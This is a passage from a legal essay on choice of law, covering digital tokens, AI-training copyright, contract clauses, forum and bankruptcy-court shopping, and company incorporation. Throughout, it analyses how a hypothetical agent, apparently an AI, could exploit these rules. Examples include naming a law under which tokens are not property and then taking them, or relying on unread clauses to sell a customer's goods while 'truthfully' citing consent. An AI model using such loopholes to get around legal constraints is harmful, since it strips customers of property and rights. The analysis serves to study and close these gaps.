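The convention also covers a change of law after the account is opened. Say Ann lends money to an agent and takes its account as security under law A, and the agent and its bank then switch the account to law B. Unless Ann consented to the switch, law A still decides whether her interest exists and how it ranks against other interests that arose before the change. But law B decides how she ranks against someone who buys the securities afterwards, so she may lose her interest to a later buyer.

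### Digital tokens and the law written into the record

A bitcoin has no issuing company, no official register in one country and no account agreement. It is an entry in a ledger copied across thousands of computers around the world. Whoever knows the private key, a secret number, can transfer the bitcoin.

Two recent texts respond by letting the people who create a token specify which law applies to it. The first is the Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law, adopted on 10 May 2023 by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on unifying private law. Principle 5 covers choice of law. The European Association of Private International Law's *UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law Adopted* (2023) explains that the Principles are recommendations to national legislators. The second text is section 12-107 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American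 states enact with small variations. New York's version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Governing Law* (2025), took effect on 3 June 2026.

Under both texts a court goes down a list and stops at the first test that gives an answer.

| Order | UNIDROIT Principle 5 | UCC section 12-107 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The law that the token expressly names for property questions | The place that the token's record expressly names as its "jurisdiction" for Article 12 |
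| 2 | The law that the rules of its system expressly name for those questions | The place that the system's rules name as that jurisdiction |
| 3 | The law of the issuer's registered seat, if there is an issuer and the public can readily find the seat | The law that a general governing-law clause in the record names |
| 4 | The law that the forum's own legislation or choice-of-law rules supply | The law that a general clause in the system's rules names |
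| 5 | (no further test) | The law of the District of Columbia |

Bitcoin has no issuer and no specified governing law. A court following Principle 5 would therefore reach the fourth test, under which the result depends on which court hears the case. An American court applying section 12-107 would fall back on the law of the District of Columbia, which has no special tie to Bitcoin. D.C. Council's *Governing law* includes the same section, so the District has at least enacted the rules.

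Principle 5 also has a wider scope, covering property questions about a token in general, while Section 12-107 applies only to matters within Article 12. The most important Article 12 rule protects buyers. Someone who pays for a token, gets control of it in good faith and has no notice of anyone else's claim takes it free of that claim. Other law decides most other questions about who acquires which rights in a token.

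Neither text contains anything like the securities convention's office requirement. Under New York's section, the chosen law governs even if the transaction "does not bear any relation" to the place whose law was chosen. Under Principle 5, anyone who acquires or deals with a token consents to the law that the principle's first three tests select. So when Ann buys a token, she consents to a law named in its record, whether or not she read the record.

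### What an agent gains by designing the system

The warehouse agent had to pay to choose the governing law, but an agent that designs a token system can choose it for free. In the formula for goods, the law at the nth event was L(pₙ), where pₙ was the place of the object. For tokens it becomes L(kₙ), where kₙ is the choice-of-law clause in force when the event happens. The agent writes the clause once, and it covers every token on the system.

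Suppose the agent runs an exchange that trades a token it designed. In a year the exchange buys 1,000 tokens at 100 each, not knowing that 20 of them were stolen. If the choice-of-law clause names a law under which stolen property stays with its owner, the exchange must return up to 2,000 worth of tokens. It keeps them all if the clause names a law that protects innocent buyers, so the choice of law is worth up to 2,000 a year to the exchange.

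That isn't necessarily an abuse. Article 12 protects innocent buyers because tokens change hands quickly and a buyer can't investigate every earlier transfer. A customer who is as likely to buy a stolen token as to lose one does about equally well under either rule. Customers who dislike the chosen law can also pay less for the token, if they have read and understood the clause. The danger comes from an agent that knows in advance which side of these disputes it will usually be on and picks the law accordingly.

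The agent could make a more extreme choice and pick a country whose law does not treat tokens as property at all. Suppose it names that country's law, B, in the record and keeps a technical power to move tokens out of customers' wallets. If it then takes Ann's token, Permitted(a, x, B) is true because the token is not her property under law B, and under Principle 5 she consented to that law. She might still sue for fraud or breach of contract, and a court might refuse to apply law B on public policy grounds, but a constraint that covered only property would allow the taking. Section 12-107 helps less here, because Article 12 does not cover whether a token can be property at all.

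Both texts limit what a designer can do by changing the clause later. Under Principle 5, a change of law does not affect property rights already established. Under the New York section, the law in force at the time of purchase determines what a buyer acquires. So the agent cannot sell tokens under law A and then cancel its customers' ownership by editing the record to say law B. But it could edit the record and wait for a later sale. If a thief then sold Ann's token, law B would decide what the new buyer got, much as Italian law did for the netsuke stolen from William Winkworth in England.

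The New York text may leave another gap, because it does not say who must attach the record containing the clause. A clause counts if it appears in a record "attached to or logically associated with" the token and readily available for review. A custodian that held Ann's bitcoin could publish such a record, naming law B, shortly before selling the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. A judge might well reject a record that the owner never approved, but the section does not plainly exclude it.

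Putting a physical object "on the blockchain" does not give its holder the same freedom. The agent could create a token that supposedly represents Ann's crate and name law B in it. Law B would then govern the token, but under the UNIDROIT Principles other law decides whether transferring the token also transfers the crate. For the crate, an English court would still start from the law of the place where it is.

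### The English reforms and the seized bitcoin

English law has settled that tokens can be property, but it has made less progress on which country's law applies to them. English lawyers traditionally divided personal property into things that people can physically possess and rights that they can enforce by suing, such as debts. A bitcoin fits neither category, but the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 provides that such a thing can still be property. The Act came into force on 2 December 2025, according to The Sovereign Group's *UK Brings The Property (Digital Assets Etc) Act 2025 Into Force* (2026). It leaves the details to judges and contains no choice-of-law rule.

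Recognising an asset as property doesn't make every property remedy available. In *Yuen v Li* (2026) a man alleged that his estranged wife had copied the 24-word phrase that unlocked his wallet and taken 2,323 bitcoin, worth at least £160 million. He sued for conversion, the usual English claim against someone who takes another person's goods. The High Court accepted that bitcoin can be property but held that conversion covers only physical things. *Cryptoassets, Conversion And The Limits Of Available Remedies* (Meredith, Mensah and Thompson, 2026) notes that courts in parts of the United States, Canada and New Zealand have been willing to extend conversion to digital assets. An agent would misread English law if it inferred that bitcoin isn't property because a claim in conversion isn't available.

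When deciding whether they have jurisdiction over a claim, English courts have mostly treated a token as located where its owner lives. In *Smithers v Persons Unknown* (2026), which concerned an alleged cryptocurrency fraud, the court found a good arguable case that the loss of an English resident's tokens happened in England. It added that debating a token's technical location would not help much, according to Mondaq's *Commercial Court Finds Good Arguable Case That, Where Cryptoassets Were Taken*.

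The owner's residence would be a good connecting factor for Ann, because an agent holding her tokens can't change where she lives. But it is circular as a test of title, because if Ann and a buyer in another country both claim a token, the court has to know who owns it before it can identify the law that decides ownership. The court could avoid this by using the residence of the last undisputed owner, but then a buyer could not tell which law applied without tracing the token's history.

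In June 2025 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposed that courts give up the search for a single law when a token system is wholly decentralised, with nobody in charge. Its project page, *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law*, says a court would instead weigh several factors to reach a just outcome, including what the parties legitimately expected and perhaps the terms of the system's protocol. Like the interest test that American courts apply to stolen art, this approach would be hard for an agent to exploit, but also hard to follow. The consultation closed on 8 September 2025, and the commission says its final report is due in 2026.

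An international treaty rule on who owns a bitcoin looks further off. According to EAPIL, HCCH's experts used bitcoin and stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady price) as test cases when they met in June and November 2025, but they agreed to begin drafting only for electronic transferable records, such as digital versions of shipping documents. They reported to HCCH's governing council in March 2026. HCCH says the experts have since proposed turning the work on tokens into a broader study of "Transactions and Relationships in Digitally Mediated Environments", which would shift attention from the token as an object to the dealings around it.

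An English judge has had to decide which country's law governs claims to more than 61,000 bitcoin. Zhimin Qian ran Ponzi schemes in China between 2014 and 2017 and used the proceeds to buy bitcoin. She later moved to London, where in 2018 police seized the devices that gave access to it. About 16,000 victims have joined proceedings in London to claim the bitcoin. They must show that they own it, and a claim for repayment from the fraudsters is not enough, according to The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026).

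The victims argued for English law, which gave them a better chance of owning the bitcoin itself and so benefiting from its huge rise in price. Their case rested partly on the claim that the assets were in Britain. On 12 October 2026 the judge, Mark Turner, chose Chinese law instead. Newsbeast's *Ποιος θα κρατήσει την περιουσία*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he did so because the victims handed over their money, heard the lies and suffered their immediate losses in China.

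Those facts were complete before Qian reached London, so she could not change them by moving. If Turner had looked to the location of the devices, Qian would have chosen the governing law by choosing where to hide. But a connecting factor that a wrongdoer can't change does not always favour the victims. Under Chinese law the victims may recover only their original investments and interest, and the British government may keep much of the rest, worth billions of pounds. The court has not yet decided who owns the bitcoin, and lawyers for the victims are pursuing an appeal.

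### Copyright: the act moves and the work stays

In each country that protects a picture, the photographer has a separate copyright that covers only what people do there. The law of the country where the copying happens therefore decides whether it was lawful. A copier can choose which law applies by choosing where to copy, even if the picture and its owner stay where they are.

This matters for AI because companies copy enormous numbers of works to train models. Many countries have a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, but the exceptions differ widely.

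| Place | Commercial mining | Main conditions | Can the owner opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Copyright Act, Article 30-4) | Allowed | The purpose is not to enjoy the expression in the work, and the use does not unreasonably prejudice the owner | No opt-out in the statute |
| Singapore (Copyright Act 2021, section 244) | Allowed | Lawful access to the work, with limits on passing copies to others | No, and contract terms that exclude the exception are void |
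| EU (Directive 2019/790, Articles 3 and 4) | Allowed under Article 4 | Lawful access | Yes under Article 4, but not against research organisations and cultural institutions under Article 3 |
| UK (Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 29A) | Not covered | Lawful access, and non-commercial research as the sole purpose | No, and contract terms cannot prevent the permitted research |

A company that copies photographs for commercial training can't rely on the British exception if it does the copying in London. In the EU it has to find out which owners have opted out. In Singapore it can ignore an opt-out if it has lawful access, and in Japan it can usually do the same. An agent could rent computers in Singapore remotely.

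The company would have to be careful about where every copy is made. Downloading pictures to a server in London and forwarding them to Singapore makes copies in both places. Japan's exception also has limits. The country's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of a database sold for data analysis, which a company may not copy for that purpose without paying.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* shows that a copyright owner's claim over AI training can depend on where the training took place, rather than where the defendant is based. Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court in 2023. It alleged that Stability had used millions of Getty's images without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that anyone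 had trained or developed the model in the UK.

Getty kept a claim based on importing the finished model into the UK. Under a long-standing rule of UK copyright law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. For pirated books, this rule completely defeats the tactic of making the copies abroad.

On 4 November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a model stored in the cloud. But Getty lost on this point because she found that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Training had exposed the model to copies and adjusted its weights (the numbers that determine what it produces), but she held that the resulting model was not itself a copy. Getty won only a narrow part of its trade mark claim, about watermarks in some generated images. In December she gave Getty permission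 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

A week after her judgment, a regional court in Munich took a different view of other models, holding in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that the models could output well-known lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The decision was open to appeal, and the technical facts were different, so the two rulings do not directly contradict each other. If a model contains copies, whoever brings it into a country brings the copies too, so training it in a foreign data centre offers much less protection.

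### The EU's attempt to reach training abroad

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem by regulating the sale of models. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must set out how they will identify and respect the opt-outs that copyright owners make under Article 4 of the 2019 directive.

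The article does not say whether it covers training outside the EU. Recital 106, an explanatory paragraph before the Act's operative rules, says that any provider placing such a model on the EU market should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

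The obvious objection is that a recital belongs to an act's preamble, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. The operative article requires compliance with EU copyright law, which does not forbid copying in Japan. A provider that trained there could argue that its policy complied fully, since it had done nothing in Europe that needed an owner's permission. On this view, the recital would extend territorial copyright worldwide without a binding rule to support it.

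Article 53 is best read as regulating a product without changing the scope of copyright. The EU often sets conditions for selling goods that depend on how they were made abroad. It can require a provider to respect European opt-outs as a condition of selling a model in Europe without declaring that the copying in Japan infringed anyone's copyright. The article's specific mention of identifying and complying with opt-outs gives this reading some support. But the legislators left the words about foreign training out of the article itself, so a provider would have a serious argument in court.

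The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the duty, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the recital's reading prevails, an agent would find this connecting factor expensive to change, because it would have to keep the model out of the EU and give up everything it would have earned there. That loss grows with the value of the market, while the cost of moving the training to another country stays about the same however much the model earns in Europe. Even under this reading, owners benefit only indirectly. The Commission can fine the provider, but a photographer whose pictures the provider copied in Japan gets no European copyright claim for that copying.

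## Choosing the law of a contract and the court for a dispute

The parties to a contract can usually choose the law that governs it, a freedom lawyers call party autonomy, and they can often choose the court as well. An agent that wants Japanese contract law usually only has to write a sentence saying so and get the other side to accept it, whereas to use Japan's copyright exception it has to do its copying in Japan.

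### How far the parties can choose

Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually known as Rome I, lets the parties to a contract choose any country's law to govern all or part of it, and change their choice later. The chosen country needs no connection with them or their business.

Article 3(3) limits this freedom for contracts whose only foreign element is the clause choosing the law. Suppose Ann, the crate and the warehouse are all in country A, and Ann and the warehouse sign a storage contract there that chooses law B. Law B governs the contract, but Ann can still rely on any rule in law A that parties cannot contract out of, such as a minimum notice period before a warehouse sells a customer's goods. According to the regulation's preamble, this is true even if the contract also chooses B's courts.

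The limit applies only if *all* the other relevant elements are in one country, so a modest foreign element may be enough to avoid it. In *Banco Santander Totta v Companhia Carris* (2016), Portuguese public transport companies had bought interest-rate swaps from a Portuguese bank under English law. They later tried to rely on a Portuguese rule about abnormal changes of circumstances. The English Court of Appeal applied the same test from an earlier treaty and did not let them, because it found enough foreign elements, such as the contracts' international standard form and the bank's matching swaps abroad. An agent that signed through a foreign company would probably have a stronger argument than the bank did.

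Many American courts follow section 187 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* (1971), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. If the parties could have settled an issue by writing an express term, such as when payment is due, the court applies the chosen law without asking for any connection. If they could not, because the issue falls under a rule that parties may not change, the clause has to pass two tests:

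- The chosen state has a substantial relationship to the parties or the transaction, or they had some other reasonable basis for choosing it.
- Its law does not conflict with a fundamental policy of the state whose law would otherwise apply, if that state also has a materially greater interest in the issue.

The Restatement illustrates the difference with a trust that has no ties outside state X but whose terms give the trustee the highest commission that state Y allows. If X caps commissions at 5 per cent and Y at 4, the court applies Y's cap, because the terms could have said 4 per cent. If X's cap is 4 and Y's is 5, the clause fails, because nobody in X could have agreed to 5 per cent directly.

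The first test is easy to pass. For example, two firms shipping goods between countries with undeveloped legal systems may choose a well-known commercial law unconnected to either of them. The second test protects more people, because a statute against the oppressive use of bargaining power can count as a fundamental policy.

American legislatures have mostly refused to go further. Little (2025) recounts in *The Current Status of the Contractual Choice of Law Clause Provisions* that almost every state rejected a 2001 revision of the Uniform Commercial Code that would have let businesses choose a law with no reasonable relation to their transaction. New York has since allowed this kind of choice for digital tokens, though the states had refused it for ordinary sales. Little also sets out the draft replacement for section 187, which the Institute's council had approved by late 2025 but its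 full membership had not. Under the draft, the other state's fundamental policy could defeat the clause even if that state did not have a materially greater interest, which would make evasion slightly harder.

### What a contract can and cannot take from an owner

A choice-of-law clause settles the rights of the people who agree to it. It can decide how widely a photographer has licensed a picture, whether a customer has waived a claim for damage, or whether a seller who has delivered a machine remains its owner until the buyer pays. It generally can't take title from anyone else. If the buyer resells the machine to Carol before paying for it, the law of the place where the machine is at the resale decides whether Carol owns it, whatever law the first contract chose. Under Rome I, a later change in the chosen law also may not harm the rights of third parties.

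So if Ann stores a crate that really belongs to Bob, no clause in her contract with the warehouse can make the crate the agent's. Ann's own property is another matter, because the constraint allows the agent to do what the owner has agreed to, and contract law determines whether she has agreed. Let L be the law that governs title to the crate, and C the law that governs the contract. The agent may do a to x if

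Permitted(a, x, L) or Consent(Ann, a, C).

The agent has to move the crate to change L. It can change C by drafting the contract.

Suppose the storage terms let the agent sell a customer's goods if she doesn't answer an email within a week. Law A would make the warehouse wait two months, while law B enforces the terms as written. If C is law B, the agent can sell Ann's crate a week after an unanswered email and say truthfully that she consented.

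Ann may never have read the terms. The Restatement notes that one side often drafts such contracts alone, sometimes in extremely small print, and that courts usually respect the choice-of-law clauses in them. A court will refuse to apply a clause if doing so would cause substantial injustice, or if the drafter got consent by deception. In one illustration, a party who wants to hide the clause tells the other that there's no reason to read the document, and the clause fails. An agent that said nothing about the clause would be more likely to have it enforced.

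A customer can sensibly sign without reading the clause. If legal advice on law B costs her 50, and the clause will cost her 10 on average, she does better to sign without the advice. With a thousand such customers, the agent gains 10,000 from a clause it drafted once, so it can afford to compare the storage law of fifty countries first, which no customer would do for one crate.

European law protects some of these customers. When a business targets consumers in their home country, Article 6 of Rome I lets them keep the protections that a contract cannot exclude under that country's law, even if the contract chooses another law. Article 8 gives employees similar protection. A person can also rely on the law of her home country to show that she never consented, if judging her conduct by the chosen law would be unreasonable. But if Ann runs a gallery and stores the crate for her business, she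 is not a consumer, so Article 6 does not protect her. She may not get the law she expects even without a choice-of-law clause, because the law of the service provider's home then normally governs a storage contract. For a company, home usually means its place of central administration, so an agent managed from B could get law B by leaving the clause out.

### Why the court matters when the law looks fixed

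Courts differ in their choice-of-law rules, so changing the court can change the governing law. Even two courts that apply the same law to a claim can reach different results, because each uses its own procedure. Procedure covers matters such as which documents the parties must disclose, whether a jury decides, and often who pays the lawyers. In some places it also covers limitation, the deadline for suing. Under Rome I, however, the law that governs a contract also governs limitation of contract claims, which removes one reason to shop for a court within the EU.

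The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ferens v. John Deere Co.* (1990) shows how much this classification can matter. Albert Ferens, a Pennsylvania farmer, lost his right hand in a combine harvester on 5 July 1982. He had bought the machine in Pennsylvania, and the accident happened there. He and his wife did not sue the manufacturer, Deere, until July 1985. These dates come from the Third Circuit's *Ferens v. Deere & Company* (1989).

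| Claim | Court | Time limit | Filed | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of warranty | Federal court in Pennsylvania | 4 years | 3 July 1985 | Yes |
| Negligence and defective product | Any court in Pennsylvania | 2 years, to July 1984 | Not filed there | No |
| Negligence and defective product | Federal court in Mississippi | 6 years, to July 1988 | 25 July 1985 | Yes |

Mississippi had no connection with the accident, but Deere did business there. A Mississippi state court would have applied Pennsylvania law to the injury claim but Mississippi's own six-year time limit for suing, because it treated time limits as procedure. A federal court in Mississippi had to do the same. The justices later asked the couple's lawyer whether they had filed there to get the longer period, and he replied that there was "no question about that", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Official Transcript*.

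The couple then asked the Mississippi court to transfer the case to the federal court in Pennsylvania, where the witnesses and documents were. Deere didn't oppose the request, and the court granted it on 8 November 1985. But the Pennsylvania court applied Pennsylvania's two-year limit and dismissed the injury claim.

The Third Circuit, the regional appeals court, upheld the dismissal. It feared that otherwise plaintiffs could file in the state with the longest limitation period and then transfer their cases home, which would make that period the limit for the whole country.

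On 5 March 1990 the Supreme Court reversed this decision by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy reasoned that transferring a case to another court should not change the law that applies to it. The couple could have stayed in Mississippi and used its six-year period, so the transfer gave them convenience but no new legal advantage. Penalising them for it would only force witnesses to travel. Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that Mississippi was "merely a way station" on the way to the court the couple wanted. They had used a federal court in Pennsylvania to get a result that a Pennsylvania state court would have refused them.

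Kennedy has the better argument about the transfer, because the couple had already gained their advantage by filing in Mississippi. The same plan would be harder today. Mississippi has since cut its general limitation period to three years. After *Daimler v Bauman* (2014), plaintiffs can usually sue a company in a state unconnected to their claim only if the company has its legal seat or main office there, or has consented.

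If a time limit counts as procedure, missing it stops Ann from suing in that court, but she still owns her crate. The property constraint still forbids the agent to sell it. Some laws also end ownership when the time runs out, so the agent has to check which kind of limit applies. One method O'Keefe and colleagues consider is to judge legality by predicting whether a court would rule against the agent. An agent that used only this method could easily predict correctly that Ann would lose and wrongly conclude that she no longer owned the crate.

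The choice of court also affects what Ann will accept in a settlement. Suppose she and the agent honestly disagree about whether unpaid fees entitle it to keep the crate, which is worth 120 to her. She has an 80 per cent chance of winning in either country, so her expected gain is 96 before costs, and each side pays its own costs. Suing in A costs her 30, which makes her claim worth 66. Suing in B costs her 90, which makes it worth 6. If the contract sends disputes to B, she should accept any offer above 6, though in A she would have held out for 66. Once she signs the settlement, the agent has her consent to keep the crate.

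### Arbitration

The parties can also agree to arbitration, in which private arbitrators rather than judges give a binding decision. The contract usually names the governing law, an institution to run the case, and the seat, which is the place whose courts supervise the process. Rome I does not cover agreements to arbitrate or to choose a court, so other rules determine whether these are valid.

An arbitrator's decision, called an award, is often easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which has more than 170 member states, a court must enforce a foreign award unless one of a few grounds for refusal applies. It may refuse if the agreement to arbitrate was invalid, if the losing side had no proper notice, or if the award dealt with matters outside the agreement. A mistake about the law is not normally a ground for refusal. If arbitrators in B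 misread law A and decide that Ann gave up her crate, she may have no way to get the mistake corrected.

Arbitration, like a choice-of-law clause, binds only those who agreed to it, so an award between Ann and the agent cannot settle whether Bob owns the crate. Arbitration can still help an agent with thousands of customers, because proceedings are often confidential. Each customer then has to discover separately that the agent's terms are open to challenge, while the agent learns from every case.

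### Limits on the choice of court

In many countries that inherited English law, a doctrine called forum non conveniens lets a judge decline a case because a court elsewhere is clearly more suitable. The reasons the US Supreme Court gave in *Gulf Oil v Gilbert* (1947) included the burden of jury duty on people with no connection to the dispute and a preference for having a judge who knows the governing law apply it. In *Piper Aircraft v Reyno* (1981), the court added that a plaintiff can't normally keep a case in America just because the law elsewhere is less favourable.

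The doctrine depends on the judge's discretion, and a clause naming the court makes it much harder to use. EU courts generally cannot use it against a defendant based in the EU. They rely instead on fixed rules, which favor consumers. If a business targets a consumer's country, she can sue it in her own courts, and it can normally sue her only there. A clause in the business's standard terms cannot take these rights away.

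American consumers get less protection. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced a clause printed on a cruise ticket that required passengers from Washington State to sue in Florida. The Court reasoned that a company carrying passengers from many places has a legitimate interest in defending lawsuits in one place, and that passengers benefit from lower fares. Fares may be lower, but a passenger from Washington who is hurt on board must still sue across the country.

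A judgment may also be useless if the other side's assets are in a country that will not enforce it. Courts commonly refuse to enforce a foreign judgment when the foreign court had no proper basis for hearing the case, when the defendant had no fair chance to respond, or when the judgment was obtained by fraud. They can also refuse on public policy grounds. These rules protect Ann if the agent wins money from her in a biased court and then tries to collect it in A. They don't help her if the agent already has the crate in B, because she then has to enforce her own judgment there, and the courts of B decide whether to enforce it.

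### How companies use choice-of-law clauses

Large American companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Julian Nyarko used machine learning to search hundreds of thousands of these contracts. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that 75 per cent had a choice-of-law clause, but only 44 per cent named a court. The low figure is surprising because practitioners tend to regard leaving out the court as close to malpractice. A related study in *Empirical Essays on the Enforcement of Domestic and International Contracts* (Nyarko, 2018) covered more than half a million contracts from 2000 to 2016. It found that international agreements chose arbitration less often than courts, contrary to the common belief that sophisticated companies prefer arbitration.

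A state with more business will appear in more contracts, so counting choice-of-law clauses does not show whether its law attracts outsiders. In *Choice of Law*, Sanga (2014) therefore compared how often contracts chose each state's law with how much contracting took place there. In nearly a million contracts from 1996 to 2012, companies disproportionately chose the law of only two states, New York and, by a much larger margin, Delaware. Sanga suggests that companies choose Delaware law partly because they are already incorporated there, and New York law because so many others use it.

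If that explanation is right, companies are not simply looking for the law that favours them most. The practitioner's article *Governing Law Clauses* goes further and calls it "a fiction" that parties choose the law with the most advantages for them. This fits contracts between two well-advised companies, since each would resist a law that favoured the other. It is weak evidence about standard terms, where one side chooses the law alone. Contracts important enough to file with the SEC are also weak evidence about standard terms, because they are mostly negotiated.

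The studies also suggest that people miss opportunities. John Coyle's *A Short History of the Choice-of-Law Clause* found that drafters sometimes added unnecessary language and sometimes left out language that would have served them better. An agent that searched for the most profitable contract wording might make fewer of these mistakes, so the mild behaviour of human drafters is a poor guide to what it would do.

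### Choosing a bankruptcy court

Both sides of a contract sign the clause naming the law or court, but an American company that files for Chapter 11, the procedure for reorganising a business that can't pay its debts, chooses the court on its own. Its choice affects thousands of creditors and employees.

The venue statute lets a company file for bankruptcy where it has its headquarters, principal place of business or main assets, or where an affiliate already has a bankruptcy case. The last option lets a company put a small subsidiary into bankruptcy in the court it wants and then file there itself. *The Real Effects of Bankruptcy Forum Shopping* (Antill and Bellon, 2024) describes how Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, got into a New York court although its main business was in Connecticut. One of its partners changed its address for receiving legal papers to Westchester County.

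Purdue wanted that court because of its precedents on third-party releases, which end creditors' claims against people who are not bankrupt themselves. Purdue's plan would have protected its owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law does not authorise this. Until then, the change of address had helped put those people's claims at risk, which an ordinary contract could not have done.

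Critics led by the law professor Lynn LoPucki argue that managers, lawyers and secured lenders choose courts that favour them at the expense of everyone else. In an early study, LoPucki and Sara Kalin found that nine of the thirty large companies that emerged from bankruptcy in Delaware between 1991 and 1996 later filed again, compared with four of seventy-five in courts outside Delaware and New York. *Whither the Race?* replied that a second filing is too narrow a test of whether a reorganisation succeeded. The sample was also small, and companies that chose Delaware may already have been in worse trouble.

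*Does Bankruptcy Forum Shopping Hurt Workers?* (Antill and Bellon, 2026) uses much better data. It links 155,059 corporate Chapter 11 cases, about 82 per cent of all those filed since 2005, to confidential census employment records. The company filed outside its home state in 22 per cent of cases, and about half of those filings were in Delaware.

Troubled companies may choose courts differently from other companies, so the study compared companies within the same neighbouring state, using about 16,000 cases from Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey. A company 62 miles closer to the Delaware court was 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to file there. If distance affects a company's prospects only through its choice of court, comparing the outcomes of near and distant companies shows the effect of filing in Delaware.

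By this method, filing in Delaware cut the chance that a reorganisation turned into a liquidation by about 31 percentage points. It also raised later employment by 6.6 people per workplace, from an average of 26.65 before filing. Cases ended sooner, and unsecured creditors were more likely to recover something.

These results support the main defence of forum shopping, which is that it rewards competent courts. American judges receive cases at random within a court, and Antill and Bellon found that judges elsewhere whose records resembled Delaware's produced similar results. Controlling for the type of judge halved the Delaware effect and left it statistically insignificant. (Their summary of January 2026 had said that it fell to zero.)

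The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about distance, because a simple comparison of companies that did and didn't file in Delaware shows almost no difference. In two checks that supported the assumption, distance predicted neither employment trends before bankruptcy nor those at nearby workplaces that never went bankrupt. But the estimates describe companies for which an hour's drive affected where they filed. We can learn little from them about a national company with affiliates everywhere and, as Antill and Bellon acknowledge, nothing about courts other than Delaware's.

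Large companies have been moving to some of those other courts. The Daily Journal's *Who Rules Big Case Bankruptcy* reports that Delaware's share of big cases fell from 69 per cent in 2013 to 23 per cent in 2020 as Houston and other courts took larger shares. That shift is hard to explain if companies only want experienced judges. Debtwire's *Fewer filings, bigger cases drive Chapter 11 trends in 2025* counts 159 mostly larger cases, of which 34 per cent went to Delaware and 21 per cent to the Houston area's federal district. One judge in that district, Christopher Lopez, handled 22 of the cases, which accounted for about a third of all the debt.

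Such concentration is possible because some courts' assignment rules let companies predict which judge they will get. Adam Levitin's *Judge Shopping in Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* found that 55 per cent of the large public company cases filed in 2020 went to three of the country's 375 bankruptcy judges. Michael Kaplan, a bankruptcy judge in New Jersey, told Bloomberg Government that lawyers need predictability because their reputations depend on the courts they recommend. Predictability helps a company plan, but creditors have no say in which judge the company selects.

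A court can make it harder for companies to choose their judge, without losing its expertise, by assigning large cases at random among more judges. New York's southern district adopted such a rule in December 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chapter 11 'Corruption' Critic Exits as Forum Shoppers Shift*. Companies that filed in White Plains could then no longer count on getting Robert Drain, who had been the only bankruptcy judge there for years. New Jersey has nine bankruptcy judges, but about half of its cases with more than $100 million in liabilities since 2018 have gone to one of them, according to *What's Going on with New Jersey Chapter 11 Case Assignments?* (2026).

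## Choosing where a company or trust is based

The founders of an American company choose its company law at the start, usually without asking anyone else, and the company can often switch to another place's law later. By contrast, it chooses its bankruptcy court only once, when it is already in trouble. People who set up trusts have a similar choice of law to company founders.

### Place of incorporation and real seat

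Company law decides who may run a company, what its directors owe its shareholders, and when its owners must pay its debts. To decide whose company law applies, American states and the UK look to the place of incorporation, where the founders registered the company. Germany and several of its neighbours have traditionally looked to the real seat, the place it is run from. In a real seat country, a company registered in London but run from Munich may not count as a company, which can leave its owners personally liable for its debts.

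According to LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), founders could form a company or similar entity for as little as $70 in some places and within an hour in others. Delaware charged $1,000 for one-hour service. LoPucki also describes four ways for an existing company to change its place of incorporation.

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Asset sale | The company sets up a second company in the new place, transfers everything to it and dissolves | Possible tax bills, and some assets are hard to transfer |
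| Merger | The company merges into a second company in the new place | Both places must allow it |
| Conversion | The company files to become a company of the new place and carries on as the same legal person | Both places must allow it |
| Domestication | A foreign company becomes a Delaware or Nevada company while still existing under its old law | Open only to companies from outside the United States |

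None of these methods requires the company to move an office, a machine or an employee. LoPucki checked the law of eight places, including Germany, India and the Cayman Islands, and found that six let companies both enter and leave by at least one method, while China and Japan allowed none.

Moving a company's real seat is much harder, because its managers have homes, offices and staff. But this obstacle depends on the managers being human. If software ran the company, a court might place the real seat at a data centre, and the software could move to another one in minutes. To prevent this, a court would have to base the seat on something else, such as where the owners live.

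### Centros and Polbud

In 1992 a Danish couple, Tony and Marianne Bryde, registered a company called Centros in England. Danish law required a new private company to have capital of 200,000 kroner, while English law set no minimum. Centros never traded in Britain. When it applied to register a Danish branch, the authorities refused because they thought Centros was really setting up its main business in Denmark and avoiding the capital rule.

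The European Court of Justice ruled for Centros in 1999. EU law lets people from one member state form a company in another and trade through branches, and the court held that choosing the country with the least restrictive rules is not in itself an abuse of that freedom. Denmark said it was protecting creditors, but the court replied that Denmark would have registered the branch if Centros had also traded in Britain, which would have left Danish creditors just as exposed. It added that creditors could see they were dealing with an English company, and that Denmark could still act against actual fraud.

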